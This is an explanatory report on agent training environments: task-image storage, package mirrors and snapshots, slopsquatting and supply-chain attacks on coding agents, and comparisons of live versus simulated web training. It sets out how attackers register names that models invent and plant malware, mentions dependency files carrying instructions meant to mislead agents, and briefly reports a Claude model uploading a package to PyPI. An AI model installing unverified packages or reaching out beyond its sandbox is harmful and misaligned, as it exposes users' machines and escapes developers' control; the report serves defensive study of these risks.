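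| Task set | Tasks | Storage | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,400 | 6 TB | 2.5 GB |
| R2E-Gym (subset) | 4,600 | 4 TB | 0.9 GB |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 29 TB | 0.9 GB |
| SWE-smith | 50,000 | 295 GB | 6 MB |
| SWE-Mirror | 60,000 | 100 GB | 2 MB |

SWE-smith's images take about 2.3 GB each, almost as much as SWE-Gym's, but hundreds of tasks from the same project share one, while SWE-Gym has an image for every task. Yang and colleagues estimate that 50,000 tasks with an image each would need 50 to 150 TB. To share images, they planted new bugs in the latest version of the code instead of restoring old versions, because the current installation steps might not work on those. *SWE-MiniSandbox* uses no images and stores only a project's Python packages, which is enough for most Python projects because they need few changes to the operating system.

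Automatic construction also determines what agents practise on, since a project that won't install never becomes a task. Badertdinov and colleagues found that some installations failed because the project needed a password for a private registry. Their design requires everything to fit in one container, so it leaves out systems that need separate databases or several services running together, which includes a lot of commercial software. Even stored images need maintenance if they rely on anything external, and the team plans to rebuild them periodically.

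### When the agent has to install something itself

A preinstalled image determines in advance which software the agent will use. This does no harm for the original weather bug, because the repair needs no new software. But suppose the user asks for a chart of the week's temperatures. A programmer might install one plotting library, find that it labels the dates badly and switch to another. If the image contains only one plotting library, the agent can't choose between libraries, and the library's presence may be a hint about the reference solution. If the image contains none, the agent has to draw the chart with whatever other software is installed.

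Upgrades are easier to prepare for, because the task's author knows which version the project should move to and can store it in advance. But a new version of one package often requires new versions of others, and the agent can only practise finding a compatible set if several versions of each are available.

An agent can't practice setting up a project from nothing if the packages are already installed, because installing them is the task. *EnvBench* (2025) has 994 such tasks in Python, Java and Kotlin, and leaves out projects that a simple script can install. *DeployBench* gives the agent a bare Linux machine with no prepared container. This practice may also help with other coding work. *DockSmith* (2026) describes a model trained to build Docker environments, and adding that training to ordinary coding practice also improved its results on SWE-bench Verified and two other coding benchmarks.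 Installing everything in advance may therefore remove a useful part of the training.

A set of packages stored on a server that the sandbox can reach is a compromise. The agent can choose a library, get a version wrong, read the error and try again, but it can't install anything left out of the set, such as an obscure library or a release from last week. The easiest way to fill the store is to keep whatever one successful installation downloaded, but then an agent that picks a different, equally good combination of versions will fail. A fuller copy of the registry avoids this but takes more space.

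For old projects, a stored set of packages can work better than the live registry. If the set contains only packages released before the project's date, the package manager can't select a later version that breaks the code. A stored set works poorly for tasks about current software, such as replacing a library after its developers announce a security flaw.

### Codex and ChatGPT

By default, Codex gives internet access to the setup script but not to the agent. This works well when the user knows the dependencies in advance. If the agent needs another library partway through a task, it has to manage without it, or the user has to change the script or allow access.

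The ready-made list of domains for dependencies makes the second option convenient, but its 71 domains include github.com, google.com and azure.com, which host much more than packages. OpenAI warns that internet access can bring in malware or vulnerable code, and that a dependency's description file can contain instructions meant to mislead the agent. Keeping the agent offline protects against some of this, but a set-up script can still download a malicious package.

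When Simon Willison tested ChatGPT's container in January 2026, programs in it couldn't contact outside sites, but pip and npm could install packages during a conversation. He had ChatGPT inspect the container, and it found settings that directed both package managers to an internal OpenAI address instead of the public registries. It also found a network setting called "caas_packages_only" and similar registry settings for Go, Java, Rust and Docker, although Rust and Docker weren't installed. The agent could therefore install a library when it needed one without general internet access. By late August, package installation seemed to have stopped working in ordinary ChatGPT, according to The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), a summary of his later test.

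OpenAI's research containers also relied on internal mirrors, partly for reliability. If a model attempts a task 128 times and installs cowsay's 41 packages each time, the sandboxes request 128 × 41 = 5,248 packages. Without a mirror, all those requests go to the public registry, which may slow down or refuse them. A mirror can download each package once and serve later requests from its own storage, so a short outage at the registry affects only packages the mirror hasn't stored yet.

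Of these arrangements, the Codex default gives the agent the least freedom and the least outside contact. A mirror lets the agent revise its choice of packages as it works, which matters for the chart and for any project it has to set up itself. But a mirror also connects the agent to a server that may itself be connected to the outside.

### Mirrors and snapshots

When an agent requests a package that a mirror has already stored, the mirror returns its copy without contacting an outside computer. If the package isn't stored, a mirror that fetches on demand requests it from the public registry and passes back whatever arrives. By naming a package, the agent can therefore trigger an outside request and bring new material into the sandbox during the episode. The sandbox has no direct route to the internet, but it is still connected through the mirror. A flaw in the mirror can also open a route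 to other sites, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

A fixed offline snapshot is a set of previously copied packages on a server with no outside connection. If the agent requests a package that isn't in the set, it gets an error. The same software can run either a mirror or a snapshot, so the agent's isolation from the internet depends on whether the server, or anything else the agent can reach through it, can connect to the outside. An agent that exploited a flaw in the snapshot's server might still damage the server or reach other internal machines, but it couldn't use that server to fetch anything from the internet.

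OpenAI has since moved towards offline training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in its frontier training keep their code environments but have no live internet connection. Under such a rule, any package an agent installs has to come from a storage server, and somebody has to add new releases to it. They can do that between training runs, when no agent is using the server.

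## Invented package names and malicious packages

A package from a public registry, downloaded directly or through a mirror, can do harm if the agent gets the name wrong or if someone has put malicious code into the correct package.

### From an invented name to running code

Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist, and the names usually sound plausible. For example, a model apparently combined the names of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real JavaScript tools for updating old code, into react-codeshift, which nobody had published. On its own, this is a small error, because the package manager reports that it can't find the package and the agent tries something else.

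Invented package names are dangerous because models invent the same ones repeatedly. An attacker can ask a model ordinary programming questions, collect the package names in its answers and check which are missing from the registry. The attacker then publishes malicious code under one of those names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can do this, and that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. When another user's agent later invents the same name and tries to install the package, the installation succeeds. The attacker's code may run immediately, because packages can include scripts that run during installation.

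This practice has the name slopsquatting. Three older attacks also put unwanted code on a computer, but they start from a different mistake:

- Misspelled names: the attacker registers a likely typing error for a popular package and waits for someone to make it. Nikolai Tschacher counted 45,334 installations of misspelled packages in two weeks, as Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, note.
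- Internal names: a company has a private package, and the attacker publishes one with the same name on a public registry. A package manager that checks both places may choose the public one, especially if it has a higher version number.
- Takeovers: the attacker gains control of a genuine package, for instance through its maintainer's account, and publishes a malicious version.

Checking the spelling of a name does nothing against the last two, because the name is correct.

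### How often models invent names

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025, is the best-known measurement of how often models invent package names. The researchers gave 16 models programming questions in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. They took package names from the install commands in the answers and also asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names, counting repeats, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from the registries. These included 205,474 different names. The average share of missing names was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open ones.

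Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore find many of the recurring names by asking a question more than once.

Those models, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and CodeLlama, are old. The researchers chose them from a January 2024 ranking. Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and they invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names. DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, invented 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed among the leading ones. The rate for commercial models has hardly changed. The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, because Churilov excluded some correct code that earlier versions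 of his paper had counted as errors because the name a Python program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it.

Small models still invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Giving the models retrieved information about packages cut the rate to 11.5%.

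### Agents that can look a name up

The models Churilov tested answered each question once, without tools, whereas an agent can check the package registry before it installs anything. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* compares plain models with coding agents on web-development tasks. The agents, which could search the web, invented about half as many package names as the plain models. Cursor, a coding program that the researchers had connected to live lookup services, invented the fewest names but still invented some. The researchers ran the agents by hand on only ten tasks, chosen because the plain models had done worst on them, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

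An agent with tools can still invent names if it doesn't use the tools to check them. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) measures how often models and agents invent names for skills, the instruction files an agent uses to do a particular job. The average rate was 36.0% for plain models and 36.9% for agents, although several agents with search did better.

A lookup also shows only that a name exists. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package by that name, but it formats text tables and was last released in 2012; the PDF tool is tabula-py. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier judged packages named in the output of coding models that run on a user's own computer, and flagged them in 179 of 823 verdicts. Half of the flagged names weren't on PyPI, and the other half had suspicious-looking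 descriptions there. Once an attacker has registered an invented name, a lookup makes it seem safe.

Agents seldom check where a package comes from. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of coding program and model on projects whose set-up instructions they had altered. The agents caught obvious misspellings in nearly every run, but most combinations accepted packages from untrusted registries. None of the four coding programs checked the registry automatically. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked assistants to install research software in 1,920 trials. Most copies of the software came with evidence of their origin, such as a digital signature. The assistants opened this evidence in 9 trials and never ran a command to verify it.

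### Invented names that people have claimed

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, uploaded an empty package called huggingface-cli to PyPI because models kept recommending that name instead of the real huggingface_hub. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz. Alibaba copied the wrong install command into the documentation of one of its projects. The download count doesn't show how many people or agents wanted the package, since mirrors and security scanners also download new packages.

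On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido claimed the invented package name react-codeshift and published a harmless package under it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, he traces the name to a set of 47 skills written by a language model and added to a public project in October 2025. Other people copied the files, so the name spread without a model having to invent it again. By the time Eriksen claimed it, 237 GitHub projects contained instructions for agents to run it. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from mirrors and scanners, and then one to four a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents, because downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero.

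Researchers at an Israeli startup collected more direct evidence, which Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*. They examined 8,265 documentation files that companies publish for AI agents and found package or domain names that nobody had registered in 120 of the files. They registered a few of the names and published packages that contacted the researchers' server when run. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included Claude, Codex and another agent called Hermes. The experiment shows that agents install unfamiliar packages on company machines. It doesn't measure how often models invent names, because the wrong names came from the companies' own documentation.

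Attackers seem to have used the method too. In October 2025, the firm Koi Security linked a malicious campaign, PhantomRaven, to names of the kind models invent. But most invented names remain unclaimed. Of the 2,282 that Churilov found, people registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, though he didn't inspect the contents of most. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had belonged to malicious packages, which the registries had since removed.

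### When the name is right and the package is bad

In September 2025, an infection called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert about it. Shan writes that it spread through maintainers' accounts and automation, and that later campaigns followed the same pattern in other registries during 2026. Malicious code that runs on a maintainer's computer can steal the credentials for publishing packages and use them to publish infected versions of the maintainer's other packages, which may reach more maintainers.

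An agent that requested one of these packages by the correct name from the correct registry still received malicious code. Choosing packages carefully offers limited protection, because each one installs others as dependencies. Bagmar and Saraf cite a finding that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

### What happens to 10,000 install commands

Suppose the agents in a training run issue 10,000 install commands, each for one package, and 5% of the names are invented. That gives 500 lookups for invented names. Suppose also that 1% of those lookups are for names that somebody has registered, roughly the share of names registered in Churilov's data.

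On an open registry, 495 of the 500 lookups fail and 5 install a stranger's package. Five could be a serious underestimate, because attackers can choose the names that models invent most often. In Churilov's data, the 104 names that all five models invented account for 2,699 of about 6,360 mentions of invented names, or 42%. If the 500 lookups followed the same pattern, somebody who owned all 104 names would receive about 212 lookups. The registries block some of the 104, and by November 2026 only one had been registered, for an empty package.

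A mirror that fetches on demand gives nearly the same result, because it gets the 5 packages from the public registry. It may also store them and keep supplying them after the registry removes them. But all requests go through a single server, where the developer can look for unusual names and block them.

With an approved list of packages, all 500 lookups of invented names fail. This is much stricter than an approved list of sites, since an agent that can reach PyPI can install anything on it. But if the list covers 98% of the 9,500 genuine requests, it blocks 190 of them. An agent may get the same error for a real package that isn't on the list as for an invented one, so it can't easily learn the difference. The other 9,310 genuine requests go through, and any of them could still fetch a package that an attacker has taken over.

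### What the defences cost

An approved list of packages probably hinders an agent little when the task is to repair an existing program. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to software projects, and only 1.3% added a new dependency. The list hinders an agent more when it has to set up a project or choose a library. Somebody also has to review every package on the list.

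Version locking has even less of a downside in a repair task. If the lock file also records a fingerprint of each package's contents, the package manager can reject a copy that has changed. Locking protects a project from a malicious release published after the developer made the lock, but not from a bad package that was already in it. Locking also preserves old security flaws. Bagmar and Saraf gave agents projects locked to versions with known vulnerabilities, and the agents installed the vulnerable versions in all 270 runs. An agent that has to upgrade a package must be able to change the lock, which removes the protection for that package.

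Under a waiting period, the package manager ignores any release younger than, say, seven days. This gives other people time to discover malicious code. It would help most against infections that spread quickly through popular packages, and less against a package that an attacker registered under an invented name months ago and few people have installed. The wait does not hinder tasks based on old projects, but in tasks about current software it can block the release that the agent needs, including an urgent security fix.

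An offline snapshot stops an agent from installing anything published after the developer made the copy. Requests for invented names fail unless somebody had already registered the name and the developer copied that package. The drawbacks are the loss of choice described earlier and the work of checking the snapshot. If the developer fills the snapshot automatically with whatever an agent installed during set-up, it will include any packages that agent installed by mistake.

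A check just before installation restricts the agent less. Bagmar and Saraf built one that examines the name, source and version before any of the package's code runs, and they report that it closed most of the gap they had found. The check runs whether or not the model examines the package itself, but it can't detect a malicious release that nobody has reported yet. For training on old projects, a checked snapshot seems the best choice, because the agent rarely needs anything newer. Tasks that depend on recent releases are harder to protect, and for them a short waiting period and an automatic check are probably worth the delay.

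### What a throwaway sandbox protects

If an agent installs a malicious package in a sandbox, deleting the sandbox also deletes the package, so the next episode starts clean. The developer's other files are safe as long as the code can't escape from the container. This is a good reason to let agents make installation mistakes in a sandbox rather than on an employee's laptop.

Deleting the sandbox doesn't undo what the code has already done. It may have copied passwords or access keys that the developer left there, or used the network connection to attack other computers. TrendAI recommends blocking all outbound traffic except to approved registries. That removes most routes out, but a registry can also accept uploads. In one incident, a Claude model uploaded a package to PyPI.

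A malicious package can also reach a machine outside the sandbox. If the agent adds it to a program's list of requirements and a developer accepts the change, the package will be installed again on a real machine. In training, a bad installation is most damaging if it happens while the developer is building the environment, because the malicious package then becomes part of the saved image from which every new sandbox starts.

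## Live websites compared with copies and simulations in training

A stored package contains the same files as the one on the public registry, so installing it gives an agent realistic practice. A copy of a website can differ much more from the original. Suppose an agent learns to book hotels on a copy where every page loads instantly, prices never change and nothing covers the buttons. The live site may load slowly, put a cookie notice over the page and raise the price between the search and the payment. An agent trained only on the copy may not know how to handle these problems.

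The realism argument for live training starts from cases like this:

1. Once in use, the agent will work on sites that change, respond slowly and contain a lot of clutter.
2. Skills learned on a simpler stand-in may not carry over to such sites.
3. So developers should train the agent on the real thing.

The first premise is true of most agents that use the web. The second needs evidence, because "may not carry over" could mean a large loss or none at all. Even a proven loss would establish the conclusion only if it were large enough to justify the drawbacks of live access and a better copy or simulation couldn't remove it.

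Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepResearcher* that training on the real web is "a fundamental requirement" for research agents, which answer questions by searching. They object that training on a fixed collection of documents assumes the collection holds every answer, while on the open web information may be missing, out of date or spread over several sites.

A fair comparison would train the same model twice with the same questions and reward, once on the live web and once on a copy or simulation of it, and then test both versions on the live web. Few published experiments come close to this, and most of those are about search.

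### Learning to search from Wikipedia or from the web

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web. Each search returned three passages. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise. The training questions came from two public sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the HotpotQA questions require combining facts from more than one page. Averaged over seven question sets, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B answered 43.1% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 27.6% after the same kind of training without a search tool.

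Zheng and colleagues trained the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B on live search results. Their agent, DeepResearcher, could also choose pages to open, and a second agent read those pages and passed on the relevant parts. They compared it with Search-R1 on the same seven sets, and another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives the results in per cent, and its Search-R1 figures are for the version that started from the base model. The last column combines the two papers' descriptions of the training data.

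| Question set | Search-R1 | DeepResearcher | Difference | Which agent trained on this set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 60.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | Both |
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 64.3 | 1.3 | Both |
| TriviaQA | 76.2 | 85.0 | 8.8 | DeepResearcher |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.9 | 66.6 | 18.7 | DeepResearcher |
| MuSiQue | 27.5 | 29.3 | 1.8 | Neither |
| PopQA | 47.0 | 52.7 | 5.7 | Neither |
| Bamboogle | 57.6 | 72.8 | 15.2 | Neither |

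DeepResearcher is ahead on every dataset in the table, but the table doesn't show that live training is the reason. Two of the three largest differences are on datasets that only DeepResearcher had trained on. Where both systems had trained on the dataset, the difference is less than two points.

The third large difference, on Bamboogle, probably has another cause. Bamboogle's questions need knowledge from outside Wikipedia, and Search-R1 was tested with its Wikipedia copy while DeepResearcher had the whole web. Zheng and colleagues also tested Search-o1, a prompted agent with no special training in search. Changing only its tools, from local documents to web access, raised its Bamboogle score from 38.4% to 53.6%. That gain of 15.2 points equals DeepResearcher's lead over Search-R1.

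Zheng and colleagues rely more on a comparison with R1-Searcher, an agent that they say was trained on local documents and then allowed to search the web. R1-Searcher scored 65.6% on Bamboogle, 7.2 points below DeepResearcher. This comparison is better, but they also say that R1-Searcher's queries were limited to English Wikipedia and that it had to summarise the first three results instead of choosing what to read.

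*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) tests transfer more directly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the Wikipedia copy and then replaced the search tool with Google, without further training. The model's score rose from 42.4% to 56.0% on Bamboogle and from 26.5% to 60.3% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but hardly changed on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. So an agent trained only on an old copy of Wikipedia can benefit from a live search engine. The researchers didn't train an agent on Google in this experiment, so it can't show how much live training would have added.

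The same experiment shows that a stand-in can be too poor to learn from. When the search tool returned random passages during training, the agent soon stopped searching. When it trained with keyword search, it learned to search increasingly often to make up for weak results. This agent still did fairly well once it had Google, scoring 49.6% on Bamboogle. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and the best agent answered eight more of them correctly.

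### A language model in place of the search engine

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) came closest to a fair test in *ZeroSearch*. They trained agents with the same method on the same questions from NQ and HotpotQA. Some agents searched Google during training, while others received search results written by a language model. All the agents used Google in the final test.

The simulator received the agent's query and wrote five documents of about 30 words each. Its prompt asked for either useful or useless documents, and the researchers made useless ones more likely as training went on. If t is the fraction of training completed, the probability of useless documents was:

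p = p_start + (p_end − p_start) × (4^t − 1) ÷ 3

For the 7-billion-parameter agent, the probability of bad search results started at 0 (p_start) and ended at 0.75 (p_end). Halfway through, 4^0.5 = 2, so the probability was 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25. It then rose to 0.75 over the second half. The agent therefore learned to search when results were good before it learned to cope with bad ones.

The following scores are the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven question sets. "Instruct" marks a model already trained to follow instructions.

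| Starting model | Trained with Google | Trained with simulated search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 28.1 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 34.2 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B instruct | 30.5 | 31.0 |

Simulated search had a higher average than live search in all six cases, but most of the differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error. The safer conclusion is that live search gave no advantage, rather than that simulation is better.

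Part of the simulator's lead came from the increasing difficulty. When half of the results were useless throughout training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 32.6%, almost the same as with Google. The simulator's size also mattered. A fine-tuned simulator with 14 billion parameters produced an agent that scored 34.5%, while one with 3 billion produced an agent that scored 30.5%, below the Google-trained agent.

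The simulator had an advantage because its prompt contained the question and the correct answer. A developer can supply the answer to a trivia question but not to an open research question, and without it the simulator might invent one. Even with the answer, the simulator made mistakes. For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, it correctly put Tom Dumoulin second but listed Geraint Thomas, who won, as third. The mistake didn't affect the reward, which depended only on second place. Sun and colleagues also excluded the text of the simulated documents from the training update, so the agent wasn't trained to repeat it.

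The simulator also depended indirectly on the live web, because to make its documents look like Google's, the researchers trained it on real searches and results they had collected. Their agents read only short extracts, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can learn to work through long web pages in simulation.

### Training on 32 million stored pages

A large store of real pages avoids both invented facts and the narrowness of Wikipedia. Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, built one with about 32 million pages from more than a million domains. They had a language model write questions from Wikipedia and BBC News articles, searched the live internet for pages related to each question, and stored the results. They then deleted the article each question came from, so that the agent had to find the answer elsewhere.

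Their agent started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They first trained it to imitate records of a larger research agent, then used reinforcement learning on the stored pages only, and tested it on the live web. On GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of research, it scored 55.6% after imitation alone and 71.3% after reinforcement learning. AgentCPM-Explore, an agent of the same size trained on the live internet, scored 63.9%. Their agent also beat AgentCPM-Explore on the other seven benchmarks in the comparison, though by less than two points on two of them.

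This is good evidence that skills learned on stored pages carry over, but weaker evidence that stored pages are better than live ones, because the two teams used different training questions and methods. The questions alone can make a big difference. Qu and colleagues got a GAIA score of 66.8% when they combined their own questions with an existing set of multi-step questions, and 58.7% when they used only the existing set.

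These search experiments also test only part of the realism argument. In the live tests by Qu and colleagues, one commercial service ran the searches, another fetched the pages, and the agent received a summary of each page. The tests were live in that the information came from the current web, but the agent never had to deal with pages as a person does in a browser, such as by closing a pop-up or finding the right button.

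### What live pages cost the experimenter

Live training requires many requests. In each training step, Zheng and colleagues had their agent make 16 attempts at each of 256 questions, with up to ten tool calls per attempt, for a total of up to 40,960 calls before each update of the model. They mention limits of around 200 requests a second. At that rate, the calls would take more than three minutes. They set up 50 servers to handle the traffic.

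Some websites blocked the requests by returning irrelevant content or not responding, so Zheng and colleagues had to add automatic retries. A blocked page can cause a good search to be scored as a failure. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts at a task succeeded, and each success had an advantage of +1.73. If a blocked page had made one of those two attempts fail, the mean reward would have fallen to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.331. That attempt's advantage would have been −0.38, so training would have discouraged a search that would otherwise have worked. Qu and colleagues note that the AgentCPM-Explore team named the instability of the live web as a major source of such errors. That team's reinforcement learning added only 3.8 points on GAIA.

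Answers on the live web also change. A stored answer to "Who is the current CEO of Apple?" becomes wrong when the company appoints a new one, and agents that find the right name then lose reward. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed time-sensitive questions from their training data. The decision is sensible, but it weakens the case for live access, because the live web's advantage over a stored copy is current information. They also kept search results for up to seven days and reused them when an agent repeated a query, so their live training was partly cached.

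Sun and colleagues put the cost of about 64,000 Google searches at $586.70, compared with $70.80 for running their largest simulator. LiteResearcher made 73.2 million searches and page requests during training, and Qu and colleagues estimate that commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for them. The stored pages also arrived faster, in about 0.17 seconds each, compared with 7.9 seconds from the commercial service.

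For a scientist, the most serious drawback of live websites is probably that nobody can repeat an experiment exactly. If an agent scores higher in June than in March, the agent may have improved, the search engine may have changed, or somebody may have published the answers. BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark from 2025, was designed to avoid this problem. It takes many of its questions from BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the open web, and pairs them with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, including the ones that support the answers. Every agent searches the same documents, so a tester can change the search tool and keep everything else the same. The tester can also see whether an agent that failed never found the right document or found it and misread it. A fixed collection doesn't test how an agent handles a site that has changed or stopped responding.

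### Agents that click through websites

An agent that fills in forms and presses buttons changes the site's state, and developers usually can't reset a live site between attempts, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues note in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025). If the agent in the hotel example made 128 practice bookings on the live site, a hotel would receive them.

Researchers have built benchmarks with both simulated and live websites. WebArena, from 2023, runs working websites on the tester's own machines, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for sharing code. REAL, from 2025, contains replicas of 11 popular commercial sites. Online-Mind2Web, also from 2025, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. The tester can check a self-hosted site's database to see whether the agent placed an order, but on a live site a person or a model usually has to judge from a record of what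 the agent did.

The gap between an agent's scores on WebArena and Online-Mind2Web doesn't measure how much performance it loses when it moves from copied sites to live ones, because the two benchmarks differ in tasks, sites and scoring. Measuring that loss would require setting the same task on a live site and on a copy of it. Testing the realism argument would also require training one agent on the live site and another on the copy.

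Chen and colleagues made a related comparison between benchmarks and a simulation of those benchmarks. In their system, DreamGym, a language model simulates the environment. It receives the agent's action, the history of the episode and some similar recorded steps, reasons about what would happen, and writes the next page and the reward. The page is a clean list of the items on it, without most of the code. The researchers argue that training data should be varied and informative and show the right consequences of actions, but doesn't have to look exactly like the real environment.

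They tried this on WebShop, where the agent shops online, on ALFWorld, where it does household tasks, and on a smaller version of WebArena. These are success rates in per cent for one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, trained with GRPO:

| Training | Steps in the actual benchmark | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| Simulation only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
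| Simulation, then benchmark | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

Chen and colleagues tested three models with two training methods, giving six comparisons per benchmark. On WebShop, training in simulation alone scored higher in two comparisons and lower in four, usually by about three points or less. On ALFWorld's household tasks, it scored lower in all six, by two to nine points, which is a real but not huge loss in transfer.

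On WebArena-Lite, agents trained only in simulation won all six comparisons, but the scores were low, between 9.1% and 14.5%. The paper's text reports success rates above 30%, which its table doesn't support, though a relative improvement of over 30% would fit. The researchers describe WebArena as unready for reinforcement learning because it is slow and hard to reset, so the agents trained on the benchmark itself may have been easy to beat. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training on WebArena is difficult than that the simulation is realistic.

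The simulation was most useful as preparation. In nine of the twelve comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, agents that practised in it and then took 5,000 steps in the actual benchmark beat agents that had taken 80,000 steps in the benchmark. If the same were true of live websites, a developer could reduce contact with outside systems by about 94% and still get a better agent. But developers can't assume this, because all three "real" environments here were built for research, and WebShop doesn't change without warning as a live website can.

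Practice on one site can also help on another, within limits. Agents trained on simulated WebShop tasks did better on WebArena than agents that had imitated WebArena examples. But performance dropped sharply when agents moved from web tasks to ALFWorld. The second premise of the realism argument is therefore sometimes true, apparently depending on how different the two environments are.

### Tools that a model or a database imitates

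Many agents work through programming interfaces instead of web pages. A request to an airline's system returns a short structured record, which is easier to imitate than a website. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) had language models write such replies from a description of the tools, the rules and one example.

Models first wrote complete records of successful episodes for the agent to imitate, expanding about 5,000 customer service examples into 90,000. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the tool replies and judged whether the agent had succeeded. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, a corrected version of τ-Bench, Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% before this training. Imitating only the original examples gave 35.7%, and imitating the expanded set gave 49.3%. Practice with simulated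 tools then raised the score to 51.0%.

Most of the gain therefore came from imitation. The practice helped more on OfficeBench, where agents work with several office programs, raising Qwen2.5-7B from 42.6% to 49.6%. These results show that agents can learn useful skills from simulated tools, but not how they would do with a real airline's system, because τ²-Bench is also a simulation, in which GPT-4.1 plays the customer.

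Consistency is a weak point of this approach. In one example from Li and colleagues, the agent requests a customer's details, and the simulator generates a plausible but made-up email address, date of birth and credit card. If the agent changes the address and requests the details again twenty steps later, the simulator should return the new address, but nothing guarantees that it will. If it doesn't, the agent could learn that its actions have no lasting effect.

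Storing the state in a database keeps a simulated environment consistent. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes generated environments with three parts: a database that holds the state, an interface that defines what the agent can do and see, and a checking program that computes the reward for each task. Once the agent changes an address, the database holds the new one until something changes it again. The environment can still be wrong about a particular airline, for example by allowing refunds that the real company refuses.

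Developers may be able to prepare an agent for unfamiliar tools without copying any of them exactly, if its training is varied enough. *Agent-World* (2026) tests this idea on 23 benchmarks covering tool use, search and coding. Its agents first imitate 40,000 recorded episodes, so interpreting the results fairly means separating what they learned by imitation from what they learned in the generated environments.

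Real interfaces also have drawbacks as training material. ToolBench, an earlier collection of tool-use tasks, relied on thousands of public interfaces run by other companies. Some of them later changed or stopped working, so an agent's score could fall even though the agent was the same. StableToolBench, from 2024, replaced these interfaces with a server that stores earlier replies and uses a language model to write a reply when a request isn't in the store. This makes scores steadier, but they no longer show how agents cope with the interfaces as they are today.

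Some large developers combine simulated and real environments. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes using simulated tools for much of the model's practice and real sandboxes for coding, where authentic results matter more.

### Where live training might still be worth it

The case for live training is weakest for questions with stable, factual answers. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, agents trained with simulated search did at least as well as agents trained with Google when both were tested with Google. Training on stored pages also carried over to the live web. A developer who trains such an agent on the live web pays more and gets noisier rewards, without a clear improvement in performance.

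A stored collection of web pages can teach an agent to check the date of a page or to prefer the newer of two reports, but it can't contain this morning's news. Whether practice with old news is enough to prepare an agent for questions about current events is an open question. Training on live and stored pages hasn't been compared for such questions, since the main experiment in live training didn't include time-sensitive ones.

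Training in simulation clearly improves agents that use tools with structured replies, at least on tests that are also simulated. The next step would be to test these agents on the real services. That needs only a limited number of supervised episodes, because the training can stay offline.

The realism argument is most plausible for agents that click through commercial websites, where slow pages, pop-ups and changing layouts matter most. No published experiment seems to have compared agents trained on such a site with agents trained on a copy of it. But a developer can add many of these difficulties to a copy by delaying pages, covering buttons, moving menus between episodes and making some requests fail. ZeroSearch added useless documents in the same way, and its agents did better when the difficulty increased gradually, which developers can't arrange on a live site. If agents trained on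 such copies still failed on the live sites, that would be a good reason to add a short live phase at the end of training.

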